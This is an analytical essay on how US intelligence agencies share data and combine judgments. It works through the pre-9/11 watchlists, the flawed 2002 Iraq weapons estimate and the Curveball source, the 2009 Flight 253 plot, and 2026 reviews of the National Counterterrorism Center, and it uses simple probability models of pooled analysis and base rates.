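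The simplest remedy would have been for the airlines to check passengers against the TIPOFF watchlist, which had included Mihdhar and Hazmi since August 24. The Federal Aviation Administration instead kept its own no-fly list of 12 names. It had access to some TIPOFF data but found them too hard to use, and the longtime chief of its civil aviation security division testified that he first heard of TIPOFF at a Commission hearing in 2004. Checking passengers against TIPOFF could have stopped the two men at the airport on September 11, when al Qaeda had no time to replace them. This would have required shared records and a rule for handling matches, but no one would have had to understand the wider plot. It would also have produced many false alarms, because TIPOFF held 60,000 names. Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper have since argued that simple searches starting from the two names could have led investigators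 to other hijackers. Without such searches, the airlines would have kept two men off one aircraft and left seventeen hijackers, including all four pilots.

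## Iraq's weapons and the case against a single judgment, 2002 to 2006

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies met, argued and wrote a single assessment, which said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Bush administration used it to argue for the invasion of March 2003, but searchers found neither the stockpiles nor an active nuclear program. The presidential commission that examined the failure wrote, "Not one bit of it could be confirmed when the war was over," as quoted in JURIST's *WMD intelligence report* (2005). Nobody had put the clues together before the September 11 attacks, but on Iraq the agencies did combine their judgments, so the case is the main American evidence on how judgment integration can fail.

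### How the agencies reached one estimate

The document was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative judgment the agencies produce on a question. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), an officer of the National Intelligence Council, a small staff that serves all the agencies, manages the drafting. Specialists from each agency comment on the draft, then argue about it in meetings. An agency that fails to persuade the others can add a dissenting footnote. The agency heads approve the final text, but the estimate belongs to the director of central intelligence, and they cannot outvote him.

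Several senators asked for the Iraq estimate in September 2002 because Congress was about to debate the use of force. An estimate typically takes three to six months. Work on this one began by September 12, and the agency heads approved it on October 1. The officers in charge had so little time that they took much of the language from papers the agencies had already written. They sent out a draft on September 23, met with the agencies' analysts for one day on September 25, and sent out a second draft the next day.

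The officers also skipped the usual review by outside experts. The Council's vice chairman told the committee's staff that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

Haste did some damage to the estimate. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the same Senate report, cites a State Department analyst who disagreed with the claim that Iraq was developing drones probably meant to deliver biological agents. He blamed the speed of the process for his failure to join the Air Force's written dissent on that point. CIA analysts said the summary should have read "we assess" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, instead of stating it as a fact. But most analysts thought more time would not have changed their main conclusions, and the committee agreed that haste did not cause the fundamental flaws. The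 agencies had held these views for years, and a longer schedule would mostly have improved the wording.

### The dissents

The argument that Iraq had revived its nuclear program depended heavily on aluminum tubes it tried to buy in 2001 and 2002. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used tubes of the same alloy and size in an artillery rocket. All the agencies accepted that well-made tubes of that alloy could work in a centrifuge, so the dispute was about why Iraq wanted them.

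The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), the estimate's summary, includes the disagreement. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence of a nuclear program but still agreed that Iraq was reviving one. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, considered the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq was pursuing an integrated nuclear program and called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". But INR relied on the Energy Department's technical experts to assess the tubes, so the two departments' dissents on that point were largely one expert opinion.

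The dissenters turned out to be right, and the estimate's procedure had let them record their dissent. This is the best evidence for keeping several agencies with their own experts. But separate agencies also reached the same wrong conclusion that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the summary contains no dissent from it.

The public also read a more certain and more unanimous assessment than the one the agencies had approved. On October 4 the director of central intelligence released an unclassified paper on the same subject as the estimate, as the Senate committee recounts in *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate* shows that the paper's opening judgment omitted the words "We judge" and the pointer to INR's alternative view. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research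 organization, found "striking differences" between the two versions.

### Curveball

The estimate's claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came largely from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who later proved to be a fabricator. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, and American agencies had no direct access to him. The Defense Department's human intelligence service handled the American side of the case, but its officers mostly translated his reports and passed them on, and never tried to find out whether he was telling the truth.

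Some American officials had doubts about Curveball before the war. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA's operations directorate did not circulate the cables that would have told every analyst working on Iraq's biological weapons about those doubts. Most of the analysts outside the CIA had his reports but did not know of the doubts. On that basis, the agencies agreed that every key part of Iraq's biological weapons program was active and that most parts were larger than before the 1991 Gulf War.

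The several agencies that agreed seemed to have separate evidence, but much of it came from one man. The economist McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, describes the error statistically. Suppose an official will act only if he is confident that a threat exceeds some level. With few observations, his estimate is too uncertain to justify action, and more observations make it precise enough. If the additional observations only repeat the old ones, the estimate looks more precise but is no more reliable.

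### What the two inquiries found

The Senate committee published its 511-page report in July 2004. Its nine Republicans and eight Democrats approved it unanimously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. They concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments, though not those about ballistic missiles, either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. The United States had had no human source inside the country reporting on Iraq's weapons since United Nations inspectors left in 1998.

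The committee blamed "group think", the tendency of group members to conform to what they believe is the consensus. Analysts expected Iraq to restart its programs once the inspectors left, so they treated its purchases of equipment with both civilian and military uses as signs of weapons work. When sources denied that Iraq had weapons, analysts assumed they were lying or ignorant. Agencies had formal methods for challenging such assumptions, including teams assigned to argue the other side, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had used them.

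Iraq bought many of its goods through front companies, and analysts took this secrecy as a sign of weapons programs because they saw no reason to hide legitimate purchases. But Iraq also used front companies to buy ordinary goods that it could have imported legally, partly because the official process was slow and partly because secrecy made corruption easier. The value of a clue depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the threat is real than if it is not. Iraq was likely to use front companies whether or not it had weapons programs, so their use was weak evidence of weapons. Analysts also attributed the lack of clear evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things, so failing to find weapons confirmed their belief, as finding them would have.

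The committee described another fault as "layering", in which analysts build one judgment on another and drop the uncertainty. Analysts working on the estimate thought that Iraq had as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agents and had made much of it in the previous year. They based this largely on a judgment that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment rested on another, which was that a particular tanker truck's presence might indicate weapons activity. Readers of the estimate could not tell that the tonnage depended on this interpretation of the truck.

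Stovepiping contributed to this failure too. An Army intelligence analyst whose center supported the CIA's view of the tubes had not spoken to anyone at the Energy Department or read its work, and had heard its position only from agencies that disagreed with it. After the estimate came out, the CIA tested whether the tubes could spin fast enough for a centrifuge, but did not invite the Energy Department. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the committee's staff. In 31 tests, only one sample reached the target speed without visible damage. It ran for 65 minutes, and an Energy Department analyst objected that a centrifuge has to run for years. Tenet, the director of central intelligence, said he did not know the agencies disagreed about the tubes until September 2002, although they had been arguing since the spring of 2001.

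The agencies had combined their judgments but not the data behind them, so Iraq is weaker evidence against integration in general than it first appears.

The reaction to September 11 probably made the error worse. The committee thought that criticism of the agencies for failing to piece together warnings of the attacks had strengthened analysts' bias toward finding weapons. CIA officials said that analysts working on terrorism now felt obliged to reach firmer conclusions however poor the intelligence was, and felt unable to set aside a report merely because nobody had confirmed it. This was a reasonable response to a missed attack, but it made false alarms more likely and would have made analysts more willing to accept a source like Curveball.

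President Bush appointed the WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Commission to examine the same failure. Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, led it. In March 2005 it reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. It recommended more than 70 changes. In the opening pages of its report, the WMD Commission (2005) writes that it had considered how a law passed in 2004 might produce a "better-integrated Intelligence Community". Its members still wanted closer integration after studying an error that every agency had shared. That makes sense if they were thinking of the withheld cables about Curveball, but less sense as a cure for shared assumptions.

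### The second meaning of stovepiping

Both inquiries concluded that political pressure had not caused the agencies' errors. Critics called the inquiries incomplete, and The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* accused the WMD Commission and the Senate committee of ignoring whether Bush and his aides had misrepresented the intelligence they received. The Senate committee had postponed examining officials' public statements until a second phase of its work.

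Seymour Hersh, an investigative reporter, had made a more specific charge in The New Yorker in October 2003. He called it "stovepiping", using the word in its second sense, in which raw reports go straight to policymakers before analysts have checked them. WBUR (2003), a Boston radio station that interviewed him, described his subject as the gaps, overrides and manipulations that had cleared the way for war. The New York Review of Books noted his account of the Office of Special Plans, a Pentagon unit that he said sifted intelligence for material supporting the administration's claims.

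The two kinds of stovepiping need different remedies. A shared database can bring a report to colleagues in other agencies, but it would not stop an official from picking out the reports he liked, and it might even give him more to choose from.

How much politics explains is still disputed. The agencies' belief that Iraq was pursuing these weapons dated from the late 1990s, as Brookings (2016) points out, when President Clinton was trying to make peace between Israel and the Palestinians and did not want to hear that Iraq was becoming more dangerous. This is good evidence that Bush officials did not create the belief, but they could still have exaggerated it or made analysts less willing to doubt it.

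### Why a cure for one failure can worsen the other

Richard Posner and the economist Luis Garicano examined both failures together in *Intelligence Failures* (2005), using organizational economics, the study of how incentives and the flow of information shape what organizations do. McKee summarizes their argument while criticizing it.

They saw rivalry behind September 11. Agencies compete for budgets, and their employees compete for promotions and good assignments. An employee competing with colleagues has reason to exaggerate the value of his information, refuse to share it, and delay reporting it so that nobody else can use it first. Economists call a contest in which rewards depend on outperforming others a tournament, and giving a rival a useful fact makes him more likely to win.

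They judged the Iraq errors differently, accepting that groupthink had played a part and that political pressure and other causes outside the organization might have mattered more. They attributed the organizational part to "inevitable tradeoffs necessitated by efficient organization design". On this view, even a well-designed agency could produce errors like those of 2002, because any design that reduces one kind of mistake permits another.

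Two of the papers they cite help explain how people in an organization come to agree too easily. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's model of herd behavior, a manager who cares about his reputation may ignore his own information and copy others, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with others. Canice Prendergast's "yes men" are employees whose bosses have no objective measure of their work and so judge it by opinion. These employees do best by reporting what the boss already thinks. Intelligence analysts are often in this position, because years may pass before anyone learns whether they were right.

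The two cures conflict because of these incentives. A director who wants to stop agencies from hoarding information can reward joint work, put rivals in the same office and ask them for one conclusion. Each analyst then learns what the others think before making up his own mind, and disagreement slows the work that earns the reward. A director who wants independent opinions can keep the agencies apart and let them compete to expose one another's errors, but the agencies then have more reason to keep their best evidence to themselves.

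In a later paper, *Why organizations fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2015) describe a similar trade-off. They argue that people with the authority to act on their local knowledge use it well but neglect work whose benefits go to others. Their example is the FBI, whose decentralization helped agents solve their own cases but, in their view, led to its failure before September 11. They present such cases as parables and do not claim to have proved what caused the failures.

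McKee objected that this account should have started with senior officials. They decide what to collect, because collection costs money, and they need a theory of the threat to decide what counts as a signal. Employees then look for evidence that fits the theory, because their careers depend on those officials. In his view competition doesn't help, because rival agencies and employees compete to please the same people. If he is right, neither merging the agencies nor separating them would have prevented the Iraq error. He has trouble explaining why INR dissented, since it worked for the same president as the other agencies, but he does explain why there were so few dissents.

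### Posner's case against centralizing, and the reply

Posner made the longer case in two books, *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) and *Uncertain Shield* (2006). He opposed the reorganization that Congress enacted in December 2004, which created the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), an official with oversight of all the agencies. He argued that a new layer at the top makes information pass through more levels, and at each level someone summarizes it and leaves things out. He also argued that centralization reduces the variety of opinions that reach the president. He considered the agencies' different histories and habits an advantage, because an enemy who surprises one agency may not surprise another. He wanted the new director to coordinate the agencies rather than run them.

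The dispute over the aluminum tubes supports him, because an intelligence community with a single nuclear office would probably have had a single opinion, and the CIA's analysts, who had influence with Tenet, would have been well placed to supply it. The chemical and biological judgments don't support him, because the agencies were just as separate there and still all accepted the same premise.

The strongest reply to Posner is in the findings of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The committee criticized the CIA's restrictions, writing that analysts cannot be expected to do their best work "while having only partial knowledge of an issue". An analyst's independent opinion about Curveball was worth little if the analyst had never seen the doubts about him. Only the people who hold unshared evidence can judge it, and they are often the people most attached to it.

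Posner could accept much of this, since agencies can share their data and still write separate assessments. But analysts who read the same files tend to make the same mistakes, so how much sharing helps depends on how independent their mistakes remain. A simple model can quantify the effect of sharing.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Garicano and Posner also cite *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), in which the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compare two ways of organizing decisions about which projects to accept, when some projects are bad and everyone's judgment is fallible. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve it, even if others have rejected it. Hierarchies reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones.

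Suppose two analysts independently examine the same cases. Each catches 60 percent of real plots and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the cases where there is no plot. If either can issue a warning alone, they miss a plot only when both analysts miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time, so they catch 84 percent. They avoid a false alarm only when neither analyst raises one, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of harmless cases, so the false alarm rate rises to 19 percent. If both must agree, they catch 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of plots and raise false alarms in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of harmless cases.

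Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the base rate, the share of cases that are real plots. The last two columns assume 1,000 cases, of which 10 are real plots.

| Who can warn | Plots caught | False alarm rate | Real plots found, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst alone | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 99 |
| Either of two | 84% | 19% | 8.4 | 188 |
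| Both must agree | 36% | 1% | 3.6 | 10 |

Letting either of two analysts issue a warning, instead of relying on one, finds 2.4 more plots and raises 89 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if each alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to an arrest. If an alarm could lead to war, there is a strong case for requiring both analysts to agree, and the October 2002 estimate seemed to meet that standard because so many agencies had agreed. But these figures assume that the analysts err independently. If they always make the same mistakes, then however many people sign, both rules give the same results as one analyst, with a 60 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false alarm rate.

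### Pooling the evidence

So far the two analysts have shared only their conclusions. We now consider one analyst who sees both sets of evidence. The standard tool here is signal detection theory, which treats each analyst's evidence as a score that is higher when the case looks more like a plot. Scores vary from case to case, and the analyst warns when a score passes a threshold.

The analyst's skill, called d′ or d-prime, is the distance between the average scores for real plots and for harmless cases, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. An analyst with a d′ of zero cannot distinguish plots from harmless cases. The model assumes that scores in each group follow a normal bell curve with the same spread, that the two analysts are equally skilled, and that the correlation between their errors is the same whether or not there is a plot.

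For a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations above the average harmless case. To catch 60 percent of plots, the average plot must be another 0.25 standard deviations above the threshold, so each analyst's d′ is about 1.53.

When one person averages the two scores, the distance between the group averages stays the same but the spread shrinks, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, falls from 1 to (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two analysts' errors. Dividing the distance by the new spread gives

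pooled d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + r))

Pooling helps only to the extent that errors are independent. If they are fully independent, r is 0 and the pooled d′ is 1.53 × 1.41, or about 2.17. With the threshold still set for 10 percent false alarms, the average plot is 0.89 above it, and the analyst catches 81 percent of plots. If r is 0.5, the pooled d′ is 1.77 and the analyst catches 69 percent. If r is 1, the pooled d′ is still 1.53 and the analyst catches 60 percent, the same as either analyst alone.

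When analysts' errors are independent, sharing evidence works better than sharing conclusions. For a fair comparison, suppose two separate analysts set their thresholds so that together they raise false alarms in 10 percent of harmless cases. They catch about 71 percent of plots if either may warn and about 73 percent if both must agree. One analyst who sees all the evidence catches 81 percent. A single analyst without shared evidence catches 60 percent, so more than half of the improvement comes from having a second opinion.

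Adding analysts is a poor substitute for making their errors independent. For n analysts whose errors all have the same correlation, the 2 in the formula becomes n and the 1 + r becomes 1 + (n − 1)r. With r at 0.5, a third analyst raises detection from 69 to about 73 percent. As more are added, detection approaches 81 percent, the rate for two independent analysts. The same limit would apply to copies of an AI model with the same correlation between their errors.

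Nobody measured r for the agencies that wrote the Iraq estimate. It was probably high for biological weapons, because the agencies relied on one man's reports and shared the assumption that Iraq was hiding something. It was lower for the tubes, because the Energy Department's engineers knew things about centrifuges that other analysts did not.

The formula leaves out an important benefit of sharing because it holds each analyst's skill fixed. Evidence about a source can change how much analysts should trust his reports. If every biological weapons analyst had learned of the doubts about Curveball, they might have thrown out the report on which all their opinions depended.

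## The National Counterterrorism Center, from the 2009 Christmas Day plot to 2026

The reorganization that Posner opposed became law in December 2004 as the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act created the DNI and made permanent the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), a new body for combining the government's information about terrorism. On Christmas Day 2009, a man whose father had warned an American embassy about him tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. By then NCTC analysts could open most of the reports they needed to identify him, so the case is a clearer test of data integration than September 11 was.

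### What Congress gave and what it withheld

Until 2005 the director of central intelligence ran the CIA, managed the other agencies and served as the president's chief intelligence adviser. The 9/11 Commission thought this was too much for one person, and George Tenet, a former director, later wrote that there was a strong case for that view. Congress gave the CIA its own director and assigned the other two jobs to the director of national intelligence (DNI).

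The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) recounts that President Bush created NCTC by executive order on August 27, 2004, about a month after the Commission reported. The center absorbed the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, set up a year earlier to merge reports of threats. Congress then wrote NCTC into law in the act and placed it under the DNI.

The law made NCTC the government's primary organization for analyzing and integrating intelligence about terrorism. NCTC also plans counterterrorism strategy, can assign roles to other agencies, and keeps the central database of known and suspected terrorists, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE).

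Congress specified that NCTC "may not direct the execution of counterterrorism operations", so its director can name the FBI as the lead agency for a threat but cannot order it to put anyone under surveillance. Congress also left intelligence that concerns only domestic terrorism to the FBI, outside the center's analytic mandate.

Congress therefore integrated data the most, judgment partly, and authority only slightly. NCTC leads the analysis of terrorist threats, but the CIA kept its own legal power to evaluate intelligence, and its analysts still study terrorism using intelligence from all sources, mainly to support the agency's work overseas. Officials later said the overlap was intentional, since a second team might catch what the first one missed. The DNI also had less power over the agencies than the title suggests. In 2011 the 9/11 Commission's two chairmen called the DNI's role over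 budgets and personnel "lamentably ambiguous".

### Fort Hood and Flight 253

The new arrangements failed twice in late 2009. In November, Army major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people and injured more than 30 at Fort Hood, Texas. According to reports cited by the House Intelligence Committee, Hasan had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, and not every agency had that information. Senator Susan Collins asked whether unnecessary restrictions on sharing were to blame. As with Mihdhar's visa, one part of the government held a fact that others could have used, but someone would still have had to decide whether the contact was dangerous.

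Several agencies collected fragments of intelligence relevant to the Christmas Day plot, mostly between mid-October and late December 2009. Some concerned al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), al Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Analysts had already warned that AQAP might attack the United States and had described some of the homemade bombs it might use. Other fragments only partly identified a man associated with AQAP and its attack planning.

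On November 18, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's father told officials at the American embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, that his son might have come under the influence of extremists and had planned to travel to Yemen. The embassy had the son's full name, and its officials recommended putting him on the No Fly List.

A name had to pass through several offices to reach the No Fly List. NCTC's staff entered names in TIDE. The FBI-led Terrorist Screening Center reviewed nominations from TIDE for the master watchlist and passed extracts to the agencies that screen travelers. The No Fly List was one of the smaller lists drawn from the master watchlist. Officials at CIA headquarters and in NCTC's watchlisting office decided that the father's warning justified an entry in TIDE but did not meet the standard for the watchlist.

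Abdulmutallab also had a valid American visa, but the State Department at first believed he did not because someone had misspelled his name. On December 25 he boarded Northwest Airlines Flight 253 in Amsterdam with a concealed explosive. It caught fire instead of exploding, injuring him and two other passengers, and the crew restrained him.

### A failure to integrate and understand

The president's staff reviewed the case within two weeks, and the White House released a summary of the review on January 7, 2010, with the *President's Report and Directive on Attempted 12/25/09 Attack* (2010). President Obama called the case "a failure to integrate and understand the intelligence that we already had", not a failure to collect it. The White House (2010) said that analysts at both the CIA and NCTC had access to all the relevant information, and that a lack of information sharing did not appear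 to have contributed. It thought the formidable barriers to sharing that existed in 2001 had largely gone.

The reviewers gave other reasons for the failure. The fragments were scattered through a large volume of other reports, and analysts in December were concentrating on imminent AQAP attacks on Americans in Yemen. Watchlisting staff did not search all the databases available to them that held more evidence against Abdulmutallab. The father's report would have been enough to watchlist his son if someone had connected it to the reports about the partly identified man. No one took responsibility for pursuing the threat to the end.

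Congress had created NCTC partly to fix unclear responsibility for terrorist threats, which the 9/11 Commission had seen in the Kuala Lumpur case. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) nonetheless found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all such threats. NCTC had too few analysts on this work and had not told them to follow every AQAP threat to the United States.

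The senators agreed that the main failure was in analysis, but some of the fourteen points of failure they listed were ordinary stovepipes. Grouping the fourteen by what went wrong gives a more mixed picture than the White House's summary.

| What went wrong | Points | The committee's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reports did not reach people who needed them | 3 | The CIA sent out a key report only after the attack, and distributed others unevenly inside the agency. An FBI analyst's misconfigured computer profile blocked her from relevant reports |
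| People with access searched too little | 3 | A CIA regional division did not check other databases, a CIA counterterrorism office ran a limited name search, and NCTC's watchlisting office did no further research |
| Analysts had reports and did not connect them | 4 | Analysts at the CIA and NCTC missed the link, as did others with reports partly identifying Abdulmutallab. Most were watching for attacks in Yemen |
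| Officials did not use a power they had | 3 | The State Department left the visa in place, officials kept him off the watchlists, and the NSA did not nominate him |
| An agency did not collect more | 1 | The NSA did not pursue chances to learn more about him |

The sorting is rough, because the committee also blamed poor search tools and fragmented databases for the CIA division's failure to find more. Still, only three or four of the fourteen points are mainly about sharing. Those few matter because wider sharing would have given more people a chance to notice the threat. The White House was describing analysts at the CIA and NCTC, but the senators thought that officers elsewhere who followed Yemen might have made the connection if the CIA had sent its report out on time, and that the FBI analyst might have identified the threat.

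The CIA and NCTC each had a chance to catch the Christmas Day plot, and both failed. Both teams were looking at Yemen for the same reason, so their mistakes were not independent, and the second team added less protection than it seemed to. Shared files and overlapping duties did not correct the expectation they had in common.

The two reviews differ most on the visa. The White House said officials would have revoked it only after combining the intelligence and watchlisting Abdulmutallab. The senators replied that the State Department has its own duty to judge who may enter the country, and that the embassy's assessment, which mentioned suspected "involvement with Yemeni-based extremists", was reason enough. A consular officer could have found the visa by searching with the passport number or with software that tolerates misspellings. On the senators' account, the State Department alone could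 have dealt with the visa using what it already knew.

The senators conceded that they had the benefit of hindsight. Officials told them repeatedly that these reports were among thousands and that other threats had looked more pressing. But an embassy had recommended that a named man not be allowed to fly, which should have set that report apart from most of the others.

The Obama White House's *Presidential Memorandum Regarding 12/25/2009 Attempted Terrorist Attack* set out corrective actions and went to ten officials, including the DNI and the heads of the CIA, the FBI and NCTC. Only the president could have given orders to all ten. The White House thought another reorganization was unnecessary. In 2012, prompted partly by Fort Hood and Flight 253, officials issued guidelines that expanded NCTC's ability to obtain, keep and analyze data from federal databases. The change made sense after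 Fort Hood but was an odd remedy for Flight 253, because the government had concluded that analysts could already reach the records in that case. It also raised new worries about Americans' privacy. A panel under John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, had meanwhile rejected one of the senators' proposals for wider access to counterterrorism information.

### Finding one plotter among half a million names

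Analysts can have every report and still not find the right person because so few of the people in their databases are planning attacks. As an invented example, suppose a database holds 500,000 names and exactly one of those people is planning an attack, a base rate of one in 500,000.

Suppose an analyst is looking for one plotter among 500,000 people and has a clue with a likelihood ratio of 30, which means a plotter is 30 times as likely to show it as anyone else. For simplicity, assume the plotter is certain to show it, so one innocent person in 30 shows it too. A search for the clue returns the plotter and about 16,700 innocent people (499,999 ÷ 30), so each person on the list is almost certainly harmless even though the clue is strong.

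A second clue of the same strength helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. One in 30 of the remaining innocent people will show it, which leaves about 560. In general,

odds after the clues = odds before × 30 × 30

and odds of 1 to 499,999 become about 1 to 556. If the second clue comes from the same source as the first, as much of the evidence did in the Curveball case, the second multiplication is a mistake. Everyone who fits the first clue also fits the second, so the list still has 16,700 names.

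| Clues | Innocent people left | Working days for 100 investigators, each checking one person a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| One | 16,700 | 167 |
| Two from the same source | 16,700 | 167 |
| Two independent | 560 | 6 |

Data integration helps when it brings together independent clues about the same person, as in the last row. It can also make the search harder. If the government merges this database with another of the same size that contains no plotter, every number in the middle column doubles.

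Real clues are less reliable than this. If a plotter shows the clue only 60 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 30 means that 2 percent of innocent people show it. The list shrinks to 10,000 names, but there is a 40 percent chance that the plotter isn't on it.

In 2006 Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, used this kind of reasoning to distinguish two activities that people often call data mining. In one, investigators start with a known suspect and follow links to other people. In the other, they search everyone's records for a pattern of behavior thought to indicate terrorism. Jonas and Harper favored the first and thought the second would waste investigators' time and intrude on innocent people.

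The base rate is higher when investigators start with a known suspect's associates, so they do not need better clues. If one of a suspect's 50 associates is a plotter, the odds for each associate are 1 to 49 before anyone looks for clues. The clue that left 16,700 strangers in the first search raises the probability that a matching associate is the plotter to 38 percent, and two such independent clues raise it to about 95 percent.

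A second weakness of patterns is that nobody knows their likelihood ratios. Banks can learn what credit card fraud looks like because they see so much of it. Terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another, so an analyst who assigns a ratio of 30 to some pattern of travel and purchases is largely guessing.

But Jonas and Harper's method cannot find a plotter who has no link to anyone under suspicion, and many recent attackers have acted alone. A pattern can also be worth using when the response is mild. If it flags 16,700 of 500,000 travelers, an airport could manage an extra bag search for that one in 30, though putting them all under surveillance would be absurd.

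Flight 253 required the easier kind of search, because the embassy had supplied a name. An analyst needed to ask what else the government knew about one young Nigerian. But the most damaging reports only partly identified him, so a narrow search on his full name could miss them, while starting from those reports meant looking for everyone who fitted a partial description. The Senate Intelligence Committee asked the DNI to plan for software that could draw connections among related reports. A service limited to matching names despite gaps and misspellings would have addressed this weakness without any new power to act.

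The House Intelligence Committee noted in 2026 that officers at the land borders had encountered hundreds of foreigners on the terrorist watchlist, and that the number had recently reached the thousands. The committee attributed the increase mostly to the government's 2025 decision to designate drug cartels as terrorist organizations, which widened the category being counted. The border agency described such encounters as an extremely small portion of the total.

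### The House committee's verdict

On August 31, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee published a bipartisan review of what had become of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The committee concluded that NCTC had "experienced some hiccups" but was effective, and more so as an independent center than it would be inside another agency. It also judged that the recommendations the government adopted had largely achieved their main purpose of helping to prevent another attack on the scale of September 11.

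They were less satisfied with the DNI. They supported creating the post but listed three continuing concerns. Successive directors had managed the agencies inconsistently, the director's office (ODNI) had grown far beyond the few hundred staff its designers intended, and presidents often preferred the CIA director's advice. People the committee interviewed said that the president's main intelligence adviser seemed to change with every administration.

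To strengthen central authority, the committee proposed giving the DNI full control over the agencies' budgets and organizing more work in joint centers modeled on the military's combatant commands. Three expert witnesses told the committee that ODNI had become too large. A smaller ODNI could still control those budgets, but cutting staff would not by itself give the director more power over the agencies.

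The members also found stovepipes that had survived or returned. Most agencies still worked in what the members called agency-centric cultures. Some had recently been publishing more reports for their own leaders that other agencies could not see. Disputes over jurisdiction had led agencies to create new restrictions on who could read their material. The committee also thought sharing with state and local partners, including fusion centers, needed to improve. The committee's announcement, *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (Byers, 2026), adds that the lessons of counterterrorism had not carried over to other areas such as counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies.

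It is harder to judge how much credit the reforms deserve. The committee wrote that many of NCTC's successes "likely go unreported" because failures attract reporters and agencies need to hide their methods.

That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, and an agency that had prevented nothing could make the same argument. The members have access to secret files and could have published a count of disrupted plots without naming sources, but they did not.

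They pointed instead to the absence of another September 11, and conceded that luck, alert citizens and foreign police also deserved credit. But attacks of that size were very rare before the reforms too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of one was 2 percent without the reforms and 1 percent with them. The chance of seeing none in 22 years would be 64 percent without the reforms and 80 percent with them, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in the reforms' favor. If the yearly chances were 10 and 5 percent, the chances of seeing none would be 10 and 32 percent, and the ratio would be 3.3. The more likely another attack seemed without the reforms, the stronger the evidence from the quiet years.

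Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the committee in May 2026 that the absence of another such attack was "a towering achievement" that had been far from certain in the years after 2001. His view supports the higher yearly risk, and many officials in those years would have agreed with him.

In *Testimony From Bruce Hoffman on Reviewing the 9/11 Commission*, a summary of his evidence, though, Hoffman warned against treating the record as proof that the system works. He doubted that September 11 was fundamentally an intelligence failure. The president's daily brief of August 2001, which warned that Bin Ladin was determined to strike the United States, was by his count the thirty-sixth such warning that year. In his view, the best intelligence does not matter if political leaders are unwilling or unable to act on it. He also thought the government was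 taking the post-2001 system apart through budget cuts and loss of staff. The FBI, for example, had cut new agents' training from 21 weeks to 16, its length before the attacks.

Hoffman's main structural complaint was the rule that keeps NCTC out of domestic terrorism, which he called "a dangerous anachronism". He cited data showing that right-wing extremists now commit most terrorist killings in the United States. If so, Congress created NCTC to assess the whole terrorist threat but gave it no mandate over the part that kills the most Americans at home. The committee left the question open because giving NCTC more data about Americans would also increase the danger of abuse. Hoffman wanted any change to include strong civil liberties safeguards and congressional oversight.

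### Sharing disrupted, 2025 and 2026

In *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Reuters, November 3), Banco and Landay (2026) reported that sharing had slowed, and in some cases temporarily stopped, during President Trump's second term. Their sources were eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. The disruption grew out of a feud between the CIA and ODNI under Tulsi Gabbard, who was DNI until she resigned in June 2026. Her office had revoked the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials, and the White House chief of staff had to intervene several times.

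In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the small staff that had managed the 2002 Iraq estimate and now works under the DNI. The council depended heavily on CIA analysts for subjects such as Iran and Russia. Two sources said its output slowed, and five said none of its assessments had focused on the war in Iran. The CIA's withdrawal mainly reduced judgment integration, because the agency kept sharing intelligence with the council while CIA analysts concentrated on their own reports.

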